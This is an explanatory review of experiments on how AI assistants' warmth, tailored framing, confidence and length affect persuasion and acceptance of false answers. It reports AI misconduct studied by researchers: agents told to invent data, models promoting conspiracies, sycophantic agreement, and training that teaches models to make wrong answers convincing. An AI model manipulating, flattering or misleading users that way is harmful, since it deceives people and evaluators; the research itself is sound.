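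Tailored framing appeared to affect how participants ranked the companies, but it made almost no difference to their ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they would be to invest in each one. The assistant's first choice gained 27.4 points relative to its last choice without tailoring and 27.6 points with it. If tailoring had made the argument much more convincing, the ratings would presumably have changed too. Ratings vary a lot between people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 10 points. Or tailoring may mainly have swayed people who were nearly indifferent between two companies, for whom a tiny change in preference could reverse the ranking. Either way, the effect on rankings is less certain than the odds ratio alone suggests.

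Facts about someone's life can be good reasons for an investment. A person close to retirement, for example, may want less risk. But the software had chosen the ranking without considering the participant, and the assistant would have used the same age and income to defend the opposite order. The personal details only made the advice seem tailored to the participant.

Participants learned only afterwards that the researchers had assigned the ranking. An adviser with a stock to sell could similarly deceive a customer by presenting the choice as a judgement about what was best for that customer, even if everything the adviser said about the stock was true.

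### A flood budget

Tailored framing did much worse in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). In this experiment, 407 British adults were asked to imagine a city called Harborview that was planning an automatic flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

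The assistant used the same prewritten counterarguments with everyone. It argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, but didn't openly disagree with them or tell participants what to decide. Each answer had one sentence, three bullet points, and encouragement to re-evaluate the budget.

The warm version also included emojis and praise for the participant's question. The tailored version included a statement that the explanation would draw on the participant's background, followed by analogies and vocabulary from their job, studies or hobbies. For example, a keen cook might have read a comparison with an overstocked kitchen.

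| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.75 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.16 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.04 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.15 | 56% |

The falls in confidence are adjusted for differences between participants, such as personality and how often they use chatbots. The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring was the most persuasive. Adding only one of them cut the effect by more than half, while adding both restored much of it.

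Yazan and colleagues also express this pattern as three coefficients: −7.16 for warmth, −7.06 for tailoring and +11.25 for the combination. The last of these applies only to an assistant that is both warm and tailored, so the predicted difference between that assistant and the plain one is

−7.16 − 7.06 + 11.25 = −2.97 points.

The figures in the table give a different result, 8.15 − 11.75 = −3.60. This adjusted difference includes any part of the effect that worked through trust. The coefficients leave that part out because they come from a statistical model that also includes how much participants trusted the assistant. Both calculations put the warm, tailored assistant slightly behind the plain one, but the gap could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval for the −3.60 runs from −10.2 to +3.0).

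Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have hurt because they made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and that emojis may have made it seem less competent. Tailoring also made each answer about 21 words longer and added analogies that may have diluted the arguments because they had no bearing on the budget.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring added just as many words to the warm assistant's advice without making it less persuasive. Perhaps personal references seem natural from a chatty assistant and odd from a formal one. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

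The differences in confidence did not lead to similar differences in decisions. In each condition, 54 to 60 percent of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Altogether, 166 of 291 initial approvers switched, while only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. People relied heavily on the advice even when it was neither warm nor tailored.

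The experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so it can't show exactly how much of the switching the conversations caused. But if people had only been having random second thoughts, far more of the initial rejecters should have switched too. The setting probably made everyone easier to sway, because participants knew only what the experts and the assistant had told them about Harborview, heard from the assistant last, and faced no real risk of flooding. Following the assistant also wasn't a mistake, since an invented city has no correct budget. That differs from experiments in which a friendly assistant gives false answers.

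### Why tailoring worked in one case only

These two experiments used the same model and were published in the same year, but tailored framing moved people towards the assistant in one and made the assistant less persuasive in the other, at least when its tone was neutral. Several differences in their designs could explain the conflicting results.

| | Stock rankings | Flood budget |
|---|---|---|
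| Details the assistant used | Age, job, education, income, household, location, values | Job or studies, hobbies |
| What it knew about the first decision | The participant's ranking and reasons | Nothing |
| What participants knew beforehand | Something about investing | Nothing about the city or the project |
| What it argued for | A particular ranking | The view that the risks were exaggerated |

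The most important difference between the stock and flood experiments is probably how relevant the tailoring was to the decision. In the stock experiment, it drew attention to things a sensible investor might weigh when choosing shares, such as their income and how many years they have left to work. In the flood experiment, it mostly added details that have no bearing on a flood barrier, such as the person's hobby.

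Other research fits this explanation. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that addressed people's criteria for a decision raised agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks. Much larger political experiments have found little or no benefit from personalising messages to the reader's background, although arguments recast in terms of the reader's moral values have sometimes been more persuasive.

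The role of relevance is still a guess, however, because neither experiment compared values with hobbies. Rahman and colleagues used many details at once, so we can't tell from their results whether values, income, or just the constant talk about "you" made the difference.

Real stakes are a less convincing explanation, because participants in the stock experiment weren't investing any money. A wrong ranking had as little consequence as a wrong decision about Harborview. The stock experiment did use real market data, and 92 percent of its participants owned shares, which may have made them take the task more seriously.

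One of the results may also be a fluke. In the pooled experiments on messages written by people, the typical difference between two versions was a *d* of about 0.2. An experiment with 120 people in each group, like the one Rahman and colleagues ran, has about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. They chose their sample size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.37, which is nearly twice as large.

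The flood experiment could reliably detect effects of at least about 9.5 points of confidence for warmth or tailoring alone, and about 13 points for the extra effect of combining them. The effects it found were smaller, at around 7 and 11 points.

Small samples can easily miss an effect of ordinary size, so the stock experiment doesn't show that matching someone's style is harmless. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, because only the larger estimates reach statistical significance. The 24-point rise in reconsideration could well shrink in a bigger study, and the zigzag pattern in the flood experiment might disappear. Neither experiment could have detected an effect as small as the 1.4-point persuasive advantage that Röttger and colleagues found for AI-assisted paragraphs.

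### Eight fundraisers

Both experiments kept the arguments fairly constant. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) allowed much more to vary. In this study, 360 people in Britain and the European Union chatted for three minutes with Alex, a GPT-4o agent raising money for a fictional wildlife charity, and then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. Alex had one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and a rational or emotional style of reasoning.

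The charity, the request for money and the 50-word limit on each reply stayed the same, but the content changed. The researchers instructed pessimistic agents never to mention hope and to dwell on loss and death, while optimistic agents talked about successes. Rational agents cited statistics, and emotional ones told personal stories. The researchers also told every agent to make up realistic data and stories to suit its personality. The comparison therefore mixes tone with emphasis framing and changes in content.

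Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (*p* = 0.07; the usual threshold is below 0.05). Pessimistic agents tended to receive more than optimistic ones, the opposite of what Genç and colleagues had predicted, but the difference was small and borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). Participants rated the pessimistic agents as less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them.

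The experiment is least informative about authority. Before the main study, the researchers asked a separate group of 193 people to identify the agents' personalities. These participants recognised optimism or pessimism 89 percent of the time, but authority or submissiveness only 59 percent of the time. Fewer than a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive agent noticed that it was submissive. If people can't tell a commanding agent from a submissive one, equal donations are weak evidence about whether a commanding tone works.

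Genç and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic agents may have made people unhappy, and that people then gave money to feel better. Psychologists call this negative-state relief, and they disagree about whether it happens. The study's own data give it little support, since people who felt better after the conversation gave more, by about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. (Rahman and colleagues describe this result the wrong way round, as if low mood had predicted larger gifts.)

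A simpler possibility is that accounts of dying animals made the charity's work seem more urgent. That effect would come from what the agents said. It would also count as manipulation, whatever their tone, because they were free to invent the accounts.

### Advice about real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, used real money rather than a virtual €10, which costs nothing to give away. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, about 150 of whom acted as advisers.

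This experiment compares sources of advice, and the conversations differed in much more than tone. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers about 65. The AI was also more likely to give facts about the charity, name an amount and explain its reasoning. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers.

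| Adviser | Trustworthiness (out of 7) | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.64 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | 4.35 | £28.30 |
| Nobody | Not applicable | £30.40 |

Participants rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations higher for trustworthiness and 0.91 higher for how convincing its advice was, both large effects. Donations did not differ significantly, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the advice. Compared with no advice, the AI might have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by about £1.

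Only 64 percent of participants believed that their human adviser was human, even though the researchers had assured them that the study involved no deception. The results for donations and for most of the ratings were the same among those who believed it.

The donations may have been so similar because the AI and human advisers recommended about the same amount. When advisers suggested a sum, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for people, although the AI gave many more reasons and participants found them more convincing.

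The AI's suggestions also seem to have depended on who it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations with participants, it suggested donating much less, apparently because it adapted to what they already wanted. An adviser that does this is unlikely to change many decisions.

### How people rate an assistant and what they do

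A larger experiment tested the effect of agreement more directly. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people spend a few minutes discussing a controversial topic with GPT-5, which took one side and behaved like either an extravert or an introvert. Matching the participant's personality had little or no effect on ratings, though introverts trusted the introverted version less. Participants rated the model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive if its opinion matched theirs.

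As Rahman and colleagues point out, though, these participants changed their opinions the least, while people who talked to a model that disagreed with them changed theirs the most. This is partly unavoidable, because people who already share a model's view have little room to move toward it. Still, asking users which version was most persuasive would have given the wrong answer.

Across the five experiments, ratings and influence repeatedly came apart.

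| Comparison | Ratings of the assistant | Opinions and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored or untailored stock advice | No detectable difference | Tailoring moved rankings closer to the assistant's |
| Different versions of the flood assistant | No detectable difference in trust | Plain version lowered confidence in the experts most; decisions were similar |
| Pessimistic or optimistic fundraiser | Pessimistic one seemed less trustworthy and competent | Pessimistic one perhaps raised more |
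| AI or human adviser on a donation | AI seemed much more trustworthy and convincing | No detectable difference |
| AI that agreed or disagreed with the user | Agreeing AI seemed more trustworthy and persuasive | Disagreeing AI changed opinions more |

The stock experiment has the most detailed evidence. Participants rated the assistant on seven qualities, including intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness and the accuracy of its ranking. Tailored framing had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. For six of the seven, the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.4 standard deviations, although they chose that limit after collecting the data. They couldn't rule out a difference that large for likeability, and the tailored version may have been slightly less likeable.

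People noticed the effect of tailored framing, rating the assistant's influence on their decision at 5.2 out of 7 with it and 4.5 without it. Noticing the influence apparently didn't stop it from working, or else people thought it was a good influence and saw no reason to resist.

Disagreeing with the advice didn't protect people much either. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the assistant's were the most likely to say that its ranking was wrong, but they also moved furthest towards it. This was partly because people who started closer had less room to move. When Rahman and colleagues measured movement as a share of the initial distance, people who started far away moved about the same share as those who started nearby.

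Individuals' ratings of the assistant did correlate with their decisions. In the fundraising experiment, each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with about €0.97 more in donations. In the flood experiment, people who thought the assistant honest and unbiased were more likely to end up rejecting the experts' budget. But in both experiments participants rated the assistant after making their decision, and some may have rated it highly because they had just followed its advice.

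A correlation across individuals also doesn't show which version of an assistant is more influential. Suppose that people who trust a cheerful fundraiser give it €6 and people who don't give it €4, and that a gloomy fundraiser gets €2 more from each group. If half of the listeners trust the cheerful fundraiser, it receives €5 per person on average. If only a quarter trust the gloomy one, it still receives €6.50, even though people who trust a fundraiser give more in both cases.

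Knowing about AI may not help people resist an assistant's influence as much as one would hope. In the flood experiment, participants who said they were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" considered the assistant less honest and impartial, yet followed it more often. They may have overestimated their ability to judge its arguments. Familiarity with jargon is also only a rough measure of understanding. Knowing the subject seems to help more. In the stock experiment, 39 percent of the self-described advanced and expert investors changed their ranking, compared with 52 percent of the others, but the difference was not significant after correction.

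The gap between ratings and behaviour matters because companies collect a lot of feedback about whether users like their products. OpenAI, for example, asks users whether they like ChatGPT's personality and uses the answers to adjust how the chatbot communicates. This feedback can show whether people enjoy a tone, but to find out whether a new framing is steering their decisions, a company would have to record what they intended to do before the conversation and what they did afterwards.

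## Error experiments: whether style leads people to accept wrong answers

Many questions people ask an assistant have a correct answer, unlike the question about the flood budget. When the assistant gives a wrong answer, such as that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy, researchers can count how often people accept it. They can also test whether people accept it more often when the answer is friendlier, more confident or longer.

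Style probably makes people slightly more likely to accept false answers, but it may make them more likely to accept true ones too. Most of the experiments also provide stronger evidence that people trust assistants than that style is the reason.

### A health assistant called Aida

*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested whether a chatty style makes people trust misinformation. The researchers told 477 American adults that the study was a test of a new health assistant, Aida. Participants chose a question from a list, and Aida's scripted replies included false health claims, such as the one about ginger.

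The Russian newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), describes the two styles. The conversational Aida greeted people, made small talk, referred to details from the start of the chat, and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The plain version did none of this. The false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

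The conversational style weakened what Liao and Sundar call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. People who held this assumption less strongly trusted Aida more, but they did not regard the conversational version as more accurate or objective.

This is an indirect effect, which is weaker evidence than a difference in trust between the two versions would be. Researchers estimate an indirect effect by multiplying how much the style changed an intermediate impression by how much trust varied with that impression. Suppose the conversational style makes Aida seem 0.4 points less mechanical, and each such point goes with 0.5 points more trust. The indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. But if small talk also makes a health assistant seem unprofessional, and that lowers trust by 0.2 points, people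 will trust the two versions equally.

The paper's abstract attributes the gain in trust to the weaker heuristic and does not report a direct effect of style. McVerry (2026) goes further in Penn State's own account, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, writing that people who received highly conversational replies were more likely to find the information credible. That may well be true, but the indirect effect is the safer claim.

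It is also uncertain how the style might affect trust. Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random, but they couldn't assign people's impressions of Aida, and people who already trusted it may have described it more kindly. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, Liao and Sundar gave a different explanation, that the conversational style raised trust by giving people a sense of social presence, roughly the feeling of dealing with someone rather than something. Both explanations could be partly right.

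The conversational style also included more than tone. An assistant that remembers what a patient said earlier shows some competence, and the patient could reasonably count that in its favour.

In the second part of the experiment, some participants could check Aida's claims. One group had to press a fact-checking button before continuing. Another group of 122 could press it or skip it, and half of them (61) pressed it. A third group saw only a cue, which McVerry describes as a small icon warning of possible errors and Век as a button that didn't work. Both agree that the cue made little difference to trust. People who checked the claims found the information less credible and trusted Aida less.

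People who chose to press the button may have been more suspicious from the start, so the group that had to press it is a useful comparison. But the researchers only tested the check on false information, so the experiment can't show how people would treat Aida after a check confirmed what it had told them.

Human-like wording made no measurable difference in another experiment, where the AI argued against false beliefs. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 percentage points after the conversations, and belief in other unsupported ideas by about 6, whether the AI's tone was neutral or more conversational. Everyone got the same underlying arguments, fitted to their own beliefs. Aida's users had much less to weigh and only a few seconds to do it. Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a surface cue such as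 friendliness should matter more in those conditions.

### The same answers with emojis

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), who also ran the flood experiment, conducted a cleaner test of warmth in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot already on the page. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot chose the *Anopheles* mosquito.

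The researchers made the warm versions by having the chatbot rewrite its neutral answers. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The table converts the main results into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the warm chatbot doubled the odds compared with the neutral one.

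| Outcome | Odds with warmth, relative to neutral | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 2.05 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with a correct answer | 1.93 | 0.057 |
| Choosing the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.347 |
| Choosing the correct answer, all questions | 1.20 | 0.225 |

The increase in odds in the first row would raise a 50 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67 percent. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth contributes to overreliance, or accepting incorrect answers from an AI.

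But warmth had almost the same effect on agreement with correct answers. Only one of the two results reached the usual threshold for significance, but both were so close to it that the difference is not meaningful. The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people a little more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot told them. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers had predicted an increase in agreement across all answers, and the increase they found was not significant (*p* = 0.077).

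People agreed with more wrong answers but did not get significantly fewer questions right. Each question had three wrong options, so some of the extra agreement may have come from people who would otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The experiment was also too small to rule out a real fall in accuracy.

The statistical adjustments may also have hidden part of the effect. The researchers adjusted the odds for participants' general trust in chatbots and for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot, but they asked about both only after participants had read the warm or neutral answers. Like the coefficients in the flood experiment, the adjusted odds therefore leave out any effect that warmth had by raising trust.

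If a warm style makes people more willing to accept any answer, whether it does harm depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose people accept an extra 10 percent of the assistant's answers, true or false. If half of its answers are wrong, as in this experiment, people will accept 50 more true answers and 50 more false ones in every 1,000. If only 5 percent are wrong, they will accept 95 more true answers and 5 more false ones. In that case the warm style would seem to do more good than harm, unless the false answers concern something as serious as cancer treatment.

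A style would be more worrying if it made true and false statements harder to tell apart. Clickbait does this on social media, although it lowers belief instead of raising it. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar had 203 adults rate mock posts, and the adults rated posts in a clickbait style as less truthful and credible. The drop was larger for accurate posts than for false ones, which narrowed the gap between them. The warmth experiment gives little sign that warmth narrows or widens this gap.

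Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to be mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots checked less, and their trust helped them when the chatbot was right but hurt them when it was wrong.

Opening more ordinary websites did not predict better answers, which is less surprising given that the researchers chose questions for their conflicting or misleading search results. Participants who said they knew more about AI and chatbots were better at finding the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong. But in the flood experiment, participants with a similar kind of familiarity followed the assistant more often, so familiarity doesn't seem to protect people reliably.

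### Confidence and length

A doctor who hesitates gives the patient a reason to seek a second opinion. In Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, Mahmud Omar, a research scientist at Mount Sinai Medical Center in New York, says that unsure doctors pause, hedge or order another test, while language models state wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how expressions of doubt affect people's reliance on AI by giving 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Participants could also consult other sources, but as Yazan and colleagues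 point out, people with access to the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

Like other hedges, "I'm not sure" changes the content of an answer as well as its tone, so it helps only if the assistant is more likely to use it when its answer is wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right and hedges 20 of its answers. If it hedges at random, a user who ignores the hedged answers avoids about 4 errors but discards about 16 correct answers. If 15 of the 20 hedges fall on wrong answers, the user avoids 15 errors and discards only 5 correct answers.

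In experiments published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's answers with its explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates tended to be too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal estimate that its answer was correct, people became better at judging which answers were right.

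Length is a reasonable cue to a human adviser's knowledge, since someone who knows nothing about boilers will usually run out of things to say about them. A language model can write 300 fluent words about a faulty boiler whether or not its diagnosis is correct. Length and confidence are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy in a model's answer than in a person's, but people seem to keep relying on them.

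### Assistants that are always wrong

Users could protect themselves by learning which assistants to ignore. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of these with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

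| | Followed the always-right assistant | Followed the always-wrong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant was at least as persuasive as the always-right one, and the researchers treat the two as equal. Participants relied heavily on the models from the start, rather than gradually coming to trust a good assistant, and became more cautious only when they had evidence of errors. Many people who ask a chatbot about knee pain or a lease clause never get such evidence, or get it too late.

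Participants were much more likely to follow a model that discussed the question with them than a bare hint stating the model's answer. They also followed models more often than human advisers (83 percent against 65 percent in the experiment that compared them). Neither result isolates the effect of style. For example, a discussion contains arguments that a hint leaves out.

The best lead about tone is the researchers' finding that flattering the participant was the strategy most associated with an adviser's success. But flattery wasn't randomly assigned, and advisers might praise people who are already starting to agree. The flood experiment did assign praise at random, as part of its warm style, and its neutral assistant was the most persuasive of the four. Flattery may work better in some conversations than in others, or it may only be a sign that the participant is already being persuaded.

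Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth helped an adviser only when participants had been very confident in their first answers. The researchers' choice of questions may partly explain this. In a pretest, 90 students got 47 percent of them right, slightly worse than chance. When questions are this counterintuitive, the wrong answer often sounds better, so an assistant can defend it without much charm.

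Other researchers have found much the same with conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative.

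The two kinds of conversation differed in content, so tone may not have affected those ratings. But as in the advice experiments, people's opinion of an assistant was a poor guide to its value. However, large changes in belief were more common when the assistant argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one.

### Training on approval

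People's ratings of answers matter beyond the laboratory because developers use them to train models. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score, *r*. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with a probability of

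1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

This probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and rises towards 100 percent as A's score increases relative to the other answer's. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true. Correct answers will tend to score well if the people comparing them can check them, but otherwise an answer that merely looks correct will score just as well, and training will produce more answers like it.

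Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a model can lead people to accept more of its wrong answers, even if no one intends it. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a working program. After training with human feedback, the models convinced evaluators more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

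Tone was probably a small part of this. The trained models also changed the content and structure of their answers, by inventing or cherry-picking evidence and writing programs that were harder to read. The experiment is better evidence that training for approval can reward hidden errors than that it rewards a pleasant tone.

Public rankings of chatbots have a similar weakness. On LMArena, people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for one, and the site ranks models with essentially the formula above. In 2024 its researchers added a term for style, which they measured by an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases:

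log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + *w* × (style of A − style of B).

The data determine *w*, the weight that voters give to style. Suppose A wins 60 percent of its votes against B, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and A's longer, more heavily formatted answers account for 0.30 of that. If both models wrote in the same style, A's log-odds would be 0.11, and it would win about 53 percent of the votes.

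Length was the most influential of these features. GPT-4o mini, a small model that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The method is rough. It may penalise an answer that is longer because it is more complete, and it does not adjust for flattery or false confidence.

Developers can also train a model directly to sound friendly, and this may make its answers worse. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford retrained five models in 2025 to be warmer and more empathetic. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included medical questions and conspiracy claims. The retrained models also agreed with users' false beliefs more often, especially when users expressed sadness.

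This differs from the experiment with emojis, in which the researchers changed only how the answers sounded. Someone using a model trained for warmth could receive more wrong answers and also be a little more willing to accept them. This combination is an obvious concern for health advice. *Does empathetic artificial intelligence influence users’ intention to accept health misinformation?* (2026) describes growing concern that the empathetic expressions that improve health consultations with AI could also help spread misinformation.

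### What has changed since

Newer models make fewer factual errors. Yazan and colleagues planned to take all six of their questions from a public collection in which users had marked both of two models' answers as bad. Current models could answer most of these correctly, so the researchers had to write five of the six themselves. Some models also refuse to mislead people on request. Costello and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, and that other models were much less effective at promoting them when told to give only accurate information.

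Models still give way to users who disagree with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The "hard-sycophantic" version had to agree with users and validate them even at the cost of accuracy. A milder sycophantic version could still raise concerns gently, and a baseline version had no special instructions. The researchers measured how often each version agreed with opinions that users had stated, and how accurate its answers were when a user repeatedly pushed for a different one.

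| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one of two user studies, 200 people discussed contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. In the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, including a complaint about noisy neighbours. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. A developer who chose a version by these ratings would reject the objective one, even though it was the most accurate.

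Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the baseline, so the ratings don't show that people want as much flattery as possible. They also don't show that flattery led anyone into error, because the question of the four-day week has no correct answer, and the versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their final emails were. People who talked to the objective version were more likely than baseline users to lose some confidence in their opinions. Losing confidence is uncomfortable, which may help explain that version's low ratings, but it is a useful first step for someone who is wrong.

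The objective version also disagreed more, so users may have rated it low because of what it said rather than how it said it. An assistant that disagreed just as often but in a warmer tone might have kept both its accuracy and its users' approval. The emoji experiment suggests this is possible in principle, because a model can add warmth to a finished answer without changing its substance.

### False claims in clinical wording

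Style can also mislead models when they read a text. Live Science describes a study, co-written by Omar, in which 20 models accepted false medical claims about 9 percent of the time in casual, Reddit-style wording and 46 percent of the time in clinical wording, such as a discharge note recommending cold milk every day for a bleeding oesophagus. Omar suggests that models have learned to associate clinical language with authority. They were less likely to accept a claim that came with an obvious rhetorical trick, such as the endorsement of a senior clinician with 20 years of experience. Live Science describes the claims as identical in both wordings, but the researchers drew some prompts from online forums and others from edited hospital notes, so differences in the material may account for part of the gap. Repeating a falsehood seems to be less effective, at least with some models. *AI chatbots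 can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a test of seven models, which affirmed a repeated false statement in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses, depending on the model. Some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

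## Persuasion experiments: rhetoric compared with information

A friendlier style seems to make people slightly more willing to accept what an assistant tells them, true or false. Other researchers have instructed models to argue for policies or against conspiracy theories using stories, moral appeals or facts, and compared how well each approach changed people's minds. Models have been most persuasive when they supplied plenty of claims and reasons. It is much harder to tell whether people weigh those claims or are simply impressed by how many there are.

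### Eight ways to argue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

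For each conversation, the software picked one of eight instructions at random.

| Strategy | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as it could, with no method specified |
| Information | Present many facts and a lot of evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and tell compelling stories |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar people |
| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the listener's own moral values |
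| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the British Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely among all of these |

Suppose the policy is a tax on flights. A model using moral reframing might describe the tax to a patriotic conservative as a way to protect the English countryside. A model given the information prompt would discuss emissions, fares and who flies most often.

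The information prompt was the most persuasive, beating the basic prompt by 2.29 points. The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37. Compared with the control group, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34. That gap is 2.26 points rather than 2.29 because the researchers averaged the two comparisons separately. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

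The result for deep canvassing is surprising because human canvassers have used the method to change attitudes lastingly. A model may be badly placed to use some of these methods, since it has no personal experiences to share and nine minutes of typing isn't long to draw somebody out. The poor result for moral reframing shows only how well these models carried out this instruction, not whether moral appeals can work.

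Personalisation added just 0.43 points, and no method of personalising added more than one point. The models, or the software that selected their replies, received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in the later experiments also details such as age and party. These experiments had far larger samples than those that tailored the framing and kept the evidence fixed, but here the evidence could change along with the framing.

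The basic prompt achieved about four fifths of the information prompt's effect, so choosing the best strategy mattered less than getting someone into the conversation.

### What one more claim is worth

Hackenburg and colleagues think information density explains much of the pattern. They had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim in about 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

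They then calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each of the eight prompts, and fitted a line through the results. The slope was 0.30 points per claim (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38), so a prompt that produced ten more claims per conversation would be about three points more persuasive. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval is wide (0.05 to 0.99) because each experiment had only eight prompts.

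The experiments don't show that the slope is the effect of adding a claim. The researchers randomised the prompts, so the prompts did cause the differences in persuasion, but they didn't randomise the number of claims. The prompts changed style as well as content. A model that follows the information prompt probably also writes longer messages and sounds more like an expert, and a model that follows the deep canvassing prompt spends much of the conversation asking questions.

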